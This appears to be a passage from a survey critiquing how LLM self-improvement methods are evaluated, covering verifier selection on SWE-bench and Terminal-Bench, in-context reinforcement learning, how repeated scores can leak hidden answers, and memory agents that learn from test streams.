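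This result is evidence for LDB, because resampling had the same tests and the same number of rounds. It doesn't conflict with the GPT-4 result, because GPT-3.5 failed about a quarter of the problems at the first attempt, so a good debugger had much more to repair than with GPT-4. Kapoor and colleagues ran retry and warming only with GPT-4, and they acknowledge that such techniques may be useful on harder programming tasks.

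### Three scores from the same attempts

Researchers have since moved to harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from GitHub. The agent must write a patch that resolves the issue and passes hidden tests written by the project's maintainers. Terminal-Bench sets longer command-line tasks, and an automatic check inspects the state of the machine after the agent finishes. An agent may run commands and read error messages as it works, since an agent working for a user can do the same. The hidden tests and the final check should run only after the agent has finished.

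A system can make five complete attempts at a task and submit one, as long as it chooses without the hidden tests. If the choice depends on the hidden tests, the result is pass@5.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) separates these quantities by reporting three scores for the same set of attempts. Pass@1 is the average score of a single attempt. The selected score is the system's score when a second model, the verifier, picks which attempt to submit. Oracle pass@N is coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of the N attempts solved, and unlike the other two scores it does not describe a system that could be deployed.

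Their verifier reads the task and the records of two attempts, and rates each attempt on a 20-level scale. It averages over all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, whereas an ordinary model judge would report only the most likely rating. If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on a rating of 15 and 0.4 on a rating of 16, the score is 15.4. The system also repeats each rating eight times and uses three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right form, and whether the record is free of signs of errors. It then runs a small tournament between the attempts to choose which one to submit.

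The averaging matters because ordinary judges often can't tell which of two long attempts is better. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. Only one of two attempts properly checked that the result was unchanged. Over 100 trials, a judge with a five-level scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and declared a tie 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin flip would give about 56 correct choices. The finer score ranked the correct attempt higher 77 times and lower 23 times.

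The results on the two coding benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Pass@1 | Selected by the verifier | Oracle pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | five, all by GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | three, by three different models | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

Comparing the three scores shows how much of the possible gain the verifier achieved. On Terminal-Bench, an oracle would have added 9.0 points to pass@1, and the verifier added 3.4, or 38% of that. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier added 2.1 of a possible 8.3 points, or 25%. Kwok and colleagues describe this as a large portion of the headroom, which is generous. If they had reported only the oracle scores, the system would have looked about six points better on each benchmark than it would be for users.

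The gains are also small in absolute terms. On Terminal-Bench 2, the verifier's improvement amounts to three of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the pass@1 figure is an average over three models of slightly different strength. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone. Compared with using that model, the verifier gained 1.4 points, or seven of 500 issues.

Giving an oracle more attempts to choose from can raise its score further. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts from the whole Terminal-Bench leaderboard, 98.9% of the tasks had at least one successful attempt. Nearly every task is therefore within reach of at least one existing system, but we can infer little from this about how well any one of those systems would serve a user.

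r* may have influenced one part of the method, the choice of scoring levels and criteria. To show that finer scales and more criteria help, Kwok and colleagues measured how often the verifier preferred a successful Terminal-Bench attempt to a failed one. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with one level to 77.5% with 20, and combining the three criteria gave 78.3%. The main experiments use 20 levels and all three criteria. If these measurements guided that choice, Terminal-Bench served partly as a validation set. Any benefit is probably slight, since there were few settings to choose from and the same settings produced a gain on SWE-bench Verified.

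Selecting among finished attempts also assumes that the user can make several. Five attempts at a Terminal-Bench task need five separate copies of the machine. This is easy to arrange for a patch to a code repository, but not for a job on a live server, which the first attempt will already have changed. Yang and colleagues (October 2026) treat actions on such tasks as irreversible. Their parallel methods draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one. None of the methods they tried on agent tasks raised the average score of the models tested.

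### The gap between coverage and selection

The distance between the oracle score and the selected score is worth measuring in its own right. Yang and colleagues split the final score into two factors:

share submitted correctly = coverage × conversion.

Conversion is the share of covered tasks on which the system submits a correct candidate. More attempts can raise coverage, but conversion improves only with a better way of choosing among the candidates.

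In their programming experiment, five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, giving 500 cases. At least one program was correct in 457 of them. Selection by the model's own judgment produced the 376 correct submissions mentioned earlier, a conversion rate of 82%. Selection by the public examples produced 453, a rate of 99%.

The judge trailed the public examples by 77 correct submissions, mostly because the judging stage often returned no valid choice. A fallback rule that submits the first available program in such cases recovered 61 of the 77, bringing the total to 437 correct submissions. The public examples still did better in the 98 cases where the candidates included both right and wrong programs. They led to a correct submission in 94 of these cases, compared with 78 for the judge with the fallback.

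The choice of selector determines whether the extra attempts appear to help. Three candidates and a judge scored 8.6 points lower on average than a single attempt by the same model. With the fallback rule they scored 3.6 points higher than the single attempt, and with the public examples 6.8 points higher. All three versions used the same generated programs. The single attempt is a strong baseline because the model may run its program on the public examples before submitting it. The 6.8-point gain therefore can't come merely from letting one side see test results, the problem that Kapoor and colleagues had exposed.

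Public examples won't always work so well. In *SFS*, Light, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write ten programs for each HumanEval problem and selected one using six tests that the model had generated. When every program came from the same prompt, the selected program was correct on 72.5% of problems, and at least one of the ten was correct on 75.0% (the coverage). When each prompt asked for a different coding style, coverage rose by 13.1 points to 88.1%, but the selected program's score rose by only 6.9 points to 79.4%. Varying the prompt did help, but measuring the improvement by coverage would make it look nearly twice as large.

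Extra candidates may not improve results on tasks that have no tests to run. On 60 competition mathematics problems, one of Yang and colleagues' models, Qwen3-Next, produced a correct answer among its three candidates 38 times. When it chose which candidate to submit, it got 30 problems right, one fewer than when it answered each problem only once.

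## Prompting a model with its own past scores

Selection uses a reward after the model has finished its answers. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead puts the reward into the prompt, so the model can use the scores of earlier attempts when making a new one. Song and colleagues presented a simple version for language models at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, testing it on number puzzles, short stories, simulated science experiments, competition mathematics and unseen abstracts. The information available to the method varied between experiments, so the results can't all be interpreted the same way.

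### The prompting loop

Song and colleagues' method never changes the model's weights, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts them to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The first prompt contains only the task. The model answers, a reward function gives the answer one or more numerical scores, and the program stores the answer with its scores. The next prompt repeats the task and adds as many stored attempts as will fit, with the word "Reward" before each score. The model answers again, and the process repeats for dozens of rounds.

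Each later prompt also contains an instruction to explore, by giving a response completely different from all the earlier ones, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between these instructions, while another lets the model choose. The numerical rewards are the only feedback, whereas in Reflexion and Self-Refine the model writes out what went wrong.

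Song and colleagues argue that this amounts to reinforcement learning inside the prompt. Their evidence, which they call a duck test, is that the model behaves as one would expect of a reinforcement learner. Its answers improve as scored attempts accumulate, and they improve less when the prompt holds only three attempts or no real rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the conclusion but sensibly calls it "apparent" reinforcement learning.

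The table sets out the signals in each experiment.

| Experiment | Accessible reward, r | Ground-truth reward, r* | Rivals' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | The model's own rating of each step | Check of the finished expression | Reflexion reads r; best-of-N selects with r* |
| Creative writing | GPT-4.1's rating of coherence | Another judge's choice between two texts | Reflexion and best-of-N read r |
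| ScienceWorld | The environment's score | The same score | Rivals that learn from feedback read it too |
| AIME and HMMT | Rating by a verifier that has the reference answer | Match with the reference answer | Unclear |
| Unseen abstracts | Overlap with the hidden abstract | The same overlap | Best-of-N selects with it; Self-Refine doesn't read it |

### Ninety per cent on the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the solution and, after each step, rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 3 (sure).

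An example prompt in the paper shows how these ratings can help. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computed 9 + 10 = 19 and then 19 − 13 = 6, which left 4 and 6. Both steps correctly received a 3, since 4 × 6 = 24. The model then added 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them, and that step received a 0. The ratings identify the last step as the mistake without anyone having to supply a solution.

The results, in per cent, were as follows.

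| Method | Puzzles solved | What counts as solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6 | The only attempt is right |
| Long chain-of-thought | 47 | The only attempt is right |
| Reflexion | 44 | Any attempt is right |
| Self-Refine | 47 | Any attempt is right |
| Best-of-N | 49 | Any attempt is right |
| ICRL, model chooses the instruction | 84 | Any attempt is right |
| ICRL, alternating instructions | 90 | Any attempt is right |

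The model never receives r* while it works, but the 90% depends on r* because it is a running maximum, the best score on each puzzle in any attempt so far, averaged over the puzzles. If the model solves a puzzle in round 12 and then writes a wrong answer in round 13 because the instruction has changed, the running maximum still counts the puzzle as solved.

When an attempt can only succeed or fail, the running maximum equals coverage. It can never fall, and it would rise with more rounds even for a method that learned nothing. Submitting the right attempt out of 50 requires knowing which one it was. Song and colleagues state in the table's caption that they report the running maximum. They also explain that they let best-of-N select with r* to make it a stronger baseline.

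The comparison with best-of-N is fair in this respect because both methods get credit for any correct attempt, but the comparison with chain-of-thought is not. Resampling with an oracle, which involves no learning, accounts for 43 of the 84 points between 6% and 90%. Only the other 41 points can be credited to the in-context method.

The comparison with long chain-of-thought is more problematic. That method prompts the model to reason at length and retry within a single answer, and it solved 47% of the puzzles without an oracle. The comparable figure for ICRL would be the success rate of its final attempt, or of an attempt chosen by the model's own ratings. The paper plots the success rate for each round, which rises and falls as the method switches between exploring and exploiting.

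A fair test could also give long chain-of-thought several tries and access to the oracle. If all puzzles were equally hard, four tries would solve 1 − 0.53⁴, or 92%, of them. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the actual figure would be lower, and long answers take more compute. This baseline is still the most likely to come close to 90%, but the evaluation doesn't include it.

An oracle is realistic in the Game of 24 because anyone with a calculator can check whether an expression uses the four numbers and equals 24. A user could therefore run the loop and stop at the first correct answer. The 90% score would then be achievable in practice, and comparing it with other methods' scores would be fair if they all had the same check.

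Earlier work on the puzzle labelled such results more clearly. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which searches over partial solutions, calls its best-of-k baseline an "oracle setup" and notes that another baseline receives ground-truth feedback. The scores listed in *Boosting of Thoughts* (2024) show why the label matters. Chain-of-thought solved 4% of puzzles with one answer, 9% with a majority vote over 100 answers and 49% when the best of 100 counted. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) has its baselines write five answers and reports the average success rate beside the overall rate, because multiple attempts inflate the overall rate. The same practice would work for ICRL without new runs, since the researchers have already scored the attempts.

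### Stories and science experiments

The creative-writing experiment comes closest to comparing methods as they could be deployed. The model had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. GPT-4.1 rated every attempt from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a fixed paragraph about a quiet dawn. That paragraph is unrelated to the assigned sentences, so the rating reveals no hidden answer, and a user could run the same judge.

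Song and colleagues then submitted one text per method for grading. For ICRL and Self-Refine they took the output of round 50, and for Reflexion and best-of-N the output that the accessible judge rated highest. A separate evaluation system, Alpaca-Eval, chose the better text in each pair, with a correction for length. ICRL won 59% of its comparisons with Reflexion, 78% with long chain-of-thought, 86% with Self-Refine and 94% with best-of-N.

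No method used r* to choose its text, so these win rates don't have the Game of 24's problem. But both judges are language models and may share preferences that human readers don't have. ICRL's advantage over Self-Refine was also smaller with other models. In four tests on open-weight systems, Self-Refine won between 30% and 52% of its comparisons with ICRL, and it did slightly better than ICRL on Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

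In ScienceWorld, by contrast, the model sees the score it is graded on while it works. The environment awards up to 100 points for completing subgoals, and the prompt shows the points beside each action. In the paper's example, the task is to change the state of water. The model earned 3 points for going to the bathroom and 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet. Its next attempt began with the same two actions and earned the same 69 points.

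Prompting a model with its own past scores is a mild form of extraction, since the points reveal which actions count as progress in the environment. A user who wants water boiled wouldn't normally supply points for subgoals.

Song and colleagues let Reflexion and Self-Refine see the current episode's rewards before writing their reflections, and describe this as a step towards a fair comparison. The average running maximum over 30 tasks was 88 for ICRL with alternating instructions, 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion. Because Self-Refine also had access to r*, that access can't explain ICRL's five-point lead over it. But it does affect how well all four figures estimate what an agent would achieve without r*, or in a laboratory where it couldn't start again after a failed attempt.

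### A verifier that has the answer

The mathematics experiments use questions from AIME and HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. A trained model with access to the answer key provides the reward, so the reward is not a proxy.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, designed this kind of verifier. It takes the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response as input, and outputs 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on the probability of that output. An output of 1 with probability 0.9 gives a reward of 0.9, and an output of 0 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2.

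Su and colleagues built the verifier to train models on questions whose answers are too varied for simple matching rules. By their count, only about 60% of the mathematics problems in their data have a single numerical answer that a rule can check. They also observe that judging a response is usually easier with a reference answer. Without one, it can be as hard as finding the first mistake in the reasoning. Their use of reference answers is legitimate because they reward the model on training questions and test it on separate ones.

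Song and colleagues apply the verifier to the test questions while the model is still working on them. This makes the verifier a slightly noisy oracle. A high reward indicates that the model should keep its answer, and a low reward indicates that it should try another.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the rival methods had this reward. Song and colleagues write that their implementations of Reflexion and Self-Refine are consistent with the earlier experiments. Reflexion normally works from an external reward, so it probably had the verifier's score. In the earlier experiments, Self-Refine used the reward in ScienceWorld but not in the Game of 24 or creative writing, so it may or may not have had it here. The paper also doesn't specify whether a question counts as solved when the last attempt is right or when any attempt is.

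The table gives the share of questions solved, in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Self-Refine | Reflexion | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
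| Qwen3-32B with thinking, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4, HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

ICRL has the highest score in four rows, ties for it in three and trails Self-Refine in one. Most scores differ by multiples of 3.3 points, as they would on a set of 30 questions, so ICRL's lead on AIME with Qwen3-32B is a single question. If Self-Refine had no access to the verifier, its 83.3% with thinking switched on is the more impressive result in that row, because Self-Refine reached it without the answer key.

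The gains over the base model are much larger, up to 24 points, but they are the hardest to interpret. The natural control is best-of-N with the verifier choosing the answer. Song and colleagues left it out because they considered Reflexion and Self-Refine the strongest baselines from the other benchmarks, yet best-of-N had scored higher than Reflexion in the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld. The prompts had room for at least 32 earlier attempts, and a model that solves 22.5% of AIME questions in one try could solve many more in 33 tries with an oracle choosing the answer. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning and how much from repeated attempts checked against the answer key.

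### How a score can carry hidden text

The experiment with unseen abstracts, described earlier, does include best-of-N. The reward was ROUGE-recall against the hidden abstract. ICRL reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 samples scored 0.44, Self-Refine levelled off at 0.45, and Reflexion at 0.46.

Scores can reveal words of the hidden abstract to a model that has never seen it. Suppose the abstract has 150 words and the score is the share of them that appear in the model's attempt. If the model replaces a sentence about robots with one about proteins and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the new sentence matches three more words than the old one. The model can keep that sentence and change something else. After many such rounds, its text contains words that the model kept because they are in the hidden abstract.

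A rough calculation shows why this can reveal more about the abstract than selection can. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing the best of 1,024 finished texts conveys at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits about the abstract, because the scores only determine which text is picked. In the loop, every score can influence the next attempt. A score with 151 possible values conveys at most log₂ 151, or about 7.2 bits, so 200 scores convey at most about 1,450 bits. That limit is more than 100 times higher than the limit for selection, with about a fifth as many reward queries. The real amount is far smaller, since most scores are close to what one would have guessed and the model uses them imperfectly.

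Song and colleagues regard the result as evidence of learning because the other explanations seem weak. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The missing wording didn't appear in more than a thousand samples, so the model wasn't just searching through text it was already likely to write. Self-Refine, which had no external reward, soon stopped improving. The model therefore seems to have found the new wording by using the score.

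The argument is good, but it needs one more control. Another 200 rounds with the scores shuffled would show how much of the rise comes from the scores and how much from longer or more varied abstracts, which tend to score higher on recall.

### Do the numbers matter?

In a related control on their three main benchmarks, Song and colleagues set every reward in the prompt to zero. The running maximum rose less than with real rewards. Asking only for different answers, with no rewards, also did significantly worse. They conclude that the gains don't come merely from trying many varied answers and counting the best.

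Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-9B repeatedly attempt 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks (ScienceWorld and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP), with earlier attempts in the prompt. The abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the experiments cover three. In one condition, the prompt showed the true rewards. In the others, the researchers flipped the rewards so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, replaced them with random values, or removed them.

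All four versions clearly beat sampling without past attempts, and their curves were almost the same. Performance was slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones on the two coding benchmarks.

The true rewards in this experiment are r*, because the same unit tests and environment scores also grade the attempts. Kwon and colleagues report the average score in each round instead of a running maximum, so no oracle picks the best attempt afterwards. Their result therefore estimates how much r* helps when a method can use it only through the prompt, and the estimate is close to zero. A running maximum over the same attempts would still benefit fully from r*, because it uses r* to select the best attempt.

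However, the estimates are not very precise. On ScienceWorld, scores were 2.0 points higher with true rewards than with none, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.7 to +10.6. On the extended HumanEval, the difference was 3.7 points, with an interval from −5.6 to +13.0. Both intervals are compatible with no effect and with a useful one. For example, ICRL's five-point lead over Self-Refine in Song and colleagues' ScienceWorld experiment is well within the first interval.

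Kwon and colleagues also tested six models on 30 problems from each coding benchmark, this time with the same five earlier attempts in every prompt. They called a case reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with flipped rewards, random rewards, or no past attempts. Only 14 of the 360 cases qualified. In another 133, the model did better with true rewards than with no past attempts, but not better than with both flipped and random rewards.

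The rule counts ties against the reward, so this result is less decisive than it looks. If a model passes every test under all three kinds of reward, the problem can't reveal a difference between them. If the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would come first by chance in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. They came first in only 14, which suggests that ties were common.

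The most useful part of the study measures how often the model repeats the attempts in its prompt. When the prompt contained no attempts, 16% of Qwen's programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts. When it contained the attempts without their rewards, 34% did. Adding the true rewards made the model repeat the best attempt more often and the worst less often, as reinforcement learning would predict, but each changed by only about one percentage point. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its share of the output from 3% to at least 13%. When the prompt gave every attempt a reward of zero, the model still copied at nearly the same rate.

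On this account, the model mostly imitates what it sees, and the rewards influence it only slightly. Song and colleagues' own measurements of Qwen3-32B are consistent with this. They randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to stories in the prompt and measured the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight it gives to each part of its input. About 29% of the 2,048 heads responded to the reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The model evidently processes the number, as Kwon and colleagues accept, but this doesn't establish that the number improves its next answer.

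The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. In their ablation, Song and colleagues report running maxima, which rise if rewards make even one attempt succeed, while an average reflects the typical attempt. In the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld, they attach rewards to individual steps. Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld prompt describes total scores for whole episodes, which don't show which action earned the points. The models also differ. Kwon and colleagues tested no very large models, and in one of their ScienceWorld tests, Qwen's average score was below zero because of penalties for serious errors.

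The form of the reward may matter as well. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words noticeably hurt performance. *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that models learned effectively from rewards alone on classification tasks, but only after changes to a simple version of the method, which failed because the model explored too little.

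Kwon and colleagues have the stronger evidence on repeated attempts at a coding problem, because they changed only the rewards. Their evidence doesn't overturn the result on unseen abstracts, since a model that copies its own earlier guesses has no obvious way to find wording that 1,024 samples had missed.

### Rewards from a majority vote

If the correct answers are unavailable, the reward has to come from somewhere else. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can use the model's assessment of its own answers. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote.

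For each test question, TR-ICRL retrieves similar questions from the same test set, without their answers. The model answers a retrieved question eight times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. The model is then told whether each attempt was right or wrong according to this label, and it writes a comment on its reasoning. After one or more retrieved questions, the model answers the original question eight times with all of this in its prompt, and a vote decides which answer to submit.

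The method does not use r*, so its result is a deployable score for anyone with a batch of similar questions. Someone with a single question would first have to find similar ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024 and from 6.9% to 14.4% on AIME 2025.

Much of this gain may come from voting. The provisional labels, which are majority votes, were right 16.6% of the time on AIME 2024 and 20.0% on AIME 2025, and the second figure is higher than the full method's score. The comparison is rough, because the labels cover the retrieved questions and the model may already have had earlier feedback in its prompt when it produced them. But it suggests that the method should be compared with a plain vote rather than a single answer.

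Jiang and colleagues attribute the success on hard questions to what they call a "lucky reward". Suppose the correct answer is 70, the majority answer is 48 and one attempt gives 52. The majority label is wrong, but the message that 52 is wrong is still true. On AIME 2024, 71.7% of the messages were accurate, although few of the labels were.

High accuracy on hard questions doesn't show that the rewards are useful. If a model gets 7.9% of questions right, a program that rejected every answer would send it an accurate message about 92% of the time, but those messages would contain no information about which attempts were better.

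The vote-based rewards had a modest effect when Jiang and colleagues tested them directly by replacing them with spurious ones. Qwen's accuracy on mathematics stayed between 70% and 71.5% with the vote-based rewards. With spurious rewards it was generally below 69%, but still higher than without the method. The gap between the two kinds of reward was wider on medical questions.

They also compared a one-step version of TR-ICRL with other methods, using a fixed token budget. It scored 71.0% on 500 MATH problems, against 69.6% for best-of-16 and 66.6% for Reflexion. On 83 problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, it scored 53.0%, against 43.4% for best-of-16 and 55.4% for Reflexion. They don't specify what selected the best of the 16 answers or how Reflexion learned that an attempt had failed. If either method relied on the answer key, it had information that TR-ICRL didn't have.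 If Reflexion did, its two-question lead on the AMC would be weak evidence that it is the better method.

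## Agents that learn from a stream of test tasks

Most of the methods described so far start afresh on every question. An agent that keeps working for the same user can instead write down what it learned from each task and read its notes before the next one. These notes form a memory, which the system adds to the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so all of the learning is in the text.

Researchers often test an agent that learns from a stream of tasks by giving it the test set one task at a time. *Evo-Memory* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of learning. The agent may be given the outcome of every task, in which case it has received r* for the whole test set by the end. Whether this inflates its score depends on which answers the feedback can still change.

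### Three ways to score a stream

In the simplest design, which Tan and colleagues' office assistants follow, feedback on task t arrives too late to change the answer and can help only with later tasks. If M(t − 1) is the memory after the first t − 1 tasks, the online score is the average over all tasks of

r*(task t, answer written with M(t − 1)).

No answer in this average benefits from its own grade, so the online score is legitimate as long as every method in the comparison gets the same feedback. It measures how well an agent does while it is still learning, including on the early tasks, when its memory is almost empty.

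If the agent may retry task t after being told that it failed, the feedback acts as an oracle for that task. Reflexion used this design on HotpotQA. A frozen evaluation avoids the problem by letting the agent learn from one set of tasks, then disabling all writes to memory before the agent attempts tasks it has never seen.

An agent that learns nothing can still raise its score by retrying failed tasks. If it solves any task with probability 0.4, whatever its notes contain, its expected score is 40%, both online and with frozen memory. If it may retry each failed task once, its expected score rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

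The condition that every method gets the same feedback is easy to overlook. Papers usually include a baseline with no memory, which can't use feedback. An agent's lead over that baseline reflects both the feedback and the method, and separating their effects requires running the same method with and without the feedback.

### A playbook with and without the answers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report several such pairs in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Their method, ACE, splits the work between three copies of one model. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator adds the lessons to a "playbook", a list of short entries, each with counts of how often it helped or harmed.

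Adding entries avoids a problem that the researchers observed in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method by Suzgun and colleagues in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task. In one run, a single rewrite shrank the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%. An agent with no memory scored 63.7%.

ACE can learn offline, from training tasks, or online, from the test stream. Online, the model answers each test question before updating its playbook, so feedback on a question can affect only later answers. The tables show whether the Reflector, which extracts lessons for the playbook, had access to ground-truth labels.

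The main agent benchmark is AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. Its normal and challenge splits each have two scores, the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant of the task. The base model is DeepSeek-V3.1, and all figures are percentages.

| Learns from | Method | Labels | Normal, tasks | Normal, scenarios | Challenge, tasks | Challenge, scenarios | Average |
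|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ReAct | – | 63.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 21.6 | 42.4 |
| Training tasks | ICL | Yes | 64.3 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Training tasks | GEPA | Yes | 64.9 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 46.4 |
| Training tasks | ACE | Yes | 76.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| Training tasks | ACE | No | 75.0 | 64.3 | 54.4 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Test stream | Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 65.5 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
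| Test stream | ACE | No | 69.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 48.9 | 59.5 |

ReAct is the basic agent that the other methods build on. ICL adds solved examples to its prompt, and GEPA automatically searches for a better prompt. ACE beat both by about 11 points without labels, even though they had labels, so access to labels can't explain its lead. Without labels, ACE's average was 14.8 points higher than ReAct's, and adding labels raised it by only another 2.2 points.

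An agent that runs code without labels still gets feedback, because it sees whether the code worked. But the Reflector's prompt for AppWorld also has a slot for a report from the task's unit tests, which AppWorld uses for grading. The paper doesn't specify whether that slot was empty in the unlabelled runs. If it was filled, the online version of ACE read r* after every test task. Its score would still be a legitimate online score if Dynamic Cheatsheet saw the same reports, but it wouldn't show that ACE can learn from ordinary execution alone.

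In the online comparison, ACE scored 59.5% after a warm-up on the training tasks. In a separate experiment without the warm-up, it scored 56.1%. Zhang and colleagues mention no warm-up for Dynamic Cheatsheet, so the closest like-for-like lead is 4.2 points rather than 7.6.

On the challenge split, ACE completed 66.0% of tasks when it could learn from the test stream (online), compared with 57.3% when it learned only from labelled training tasks (offline). On the normal split, the offline version did better. Online learning probably helped on the challenge split because those tasks use apps that are missing from the training tasks, so an agent can learn their quirks only during the test. This benefit is real, but it makes the online score a poor comparison for a system that attempts each test task without learning from earlier ones. Online ACE also beat the leading entry on AppWorld's public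 leaderboard on the challenge split, though the paper sensibly treats that entry as a rough reference and not a baseline.

Labels matter more in the finance tasks, where the label is the correct answer. In FiNER, the model tags figures in company reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it applies financial concepts in calculations.

| Learns from | Method | Labels | FiNER | Formula | Average |
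|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Base model | – | 70.7 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| Training questions | ICL | Yes | 72.3 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Training questions | MIPROv2 | Yes | 72.4 | 69.5 | 70.9 |
| Training questions | GEPA | Yes | 73.5 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| Training questions | ACE | Yes | 78.3 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| Training questions | ACE | No | 71.1 | 83.0 | 77.1 |
| Test stream | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
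| Test stream | Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Test stream | ACE | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| Test stream | ACE | No | 67.3 | 78.5 | 72.9 |

All three rival offline methods, including MIPROv2 (another prompt optimiser), had labels from the training questions, which is ordinary supervised learning. Labels reveal answers to test questions only in the rows for the test stream. Those rows allow a clean comparison because they list both methods with and without labels.

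Replacing Dynamic Cheatsheet with ACE raises the average score by 7.5 points without labels and by 4.8 points with them. Supplying labels raises Dynamic Cheatsheet's average by 6.4 points and ACE's by 3.7, so labels help nearly as much as the change of method. If the paper had compared only ACE with labels and Dynamic Cheatsheet without them, the gap would have been 11.2 points, of which 3.7 to 6.4 would have come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 6.2 points, which matches the mean of the two comparisons that give both methods the same access to labels.

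The results behind the average differ sharply by task. On FiNER, labels raised online ACE's score by 9.4 points. Without them, it scored below both Dynamic Cheatsheet and the base model, which has no memory. On Formula, online ACE did slightly better without labels than with them. The Formula scores are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions, so the difference is probably only four questions.

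FiNER's long list of tags may explain why labels help so much. Telling a model that its tag is wrong rules out only one of 139 options, while giving the correct tag conveys up to log₂ 139, or about 7.1 bits. FiNER also has no program to run, so without labels the Reflector has little to go on except the model's own reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both methods may degrade when feedback is unreliable. The loss didn't occur with every model, however. Unlabelled ACE beat the base model on FiNER by 1.7 points with GPT-5.1 and by 3.9 points with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

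A firm whose accountants correct every tag would have these labels, and the online score with labels describes what that firm could expect. A simpler control that pastes the questions corrected so far into the prompt, with no Reflector or Curator, would help show whether the gain comes from the playbook. The paper tests ICL only with training examples.

### Who hears the outcome

Three papers from 2026 set out clearly what their agents learn after each task, and they make different choices.

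*OPD-Evolver* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts every memory method with an empty memory and gives it a success or failure signal after the agent finishes each task. No method sees the correct answer or an expert's solution. Each method therefore gets one reward query per task, so the methods are compared on equal terms as far as the test stream is concerned.

They aren't equal in other respects, because OPD-Evolver's weights had further training on 7,000 separate tasks, which taught the model to choose, use, write and tidy up memories. The table shows how much of the gain depends on this training. It gives success rates in per cent for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three sets of coding tasks.

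| Version | Shell commands | Security puzzles | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.4 | 26.0 | 38.9 |
| Memory, without the extra training | 32.1 | 28.0 | 39.2 |
| Full OPD-Evolver | 36.2 | 34.0 | 45.9 |

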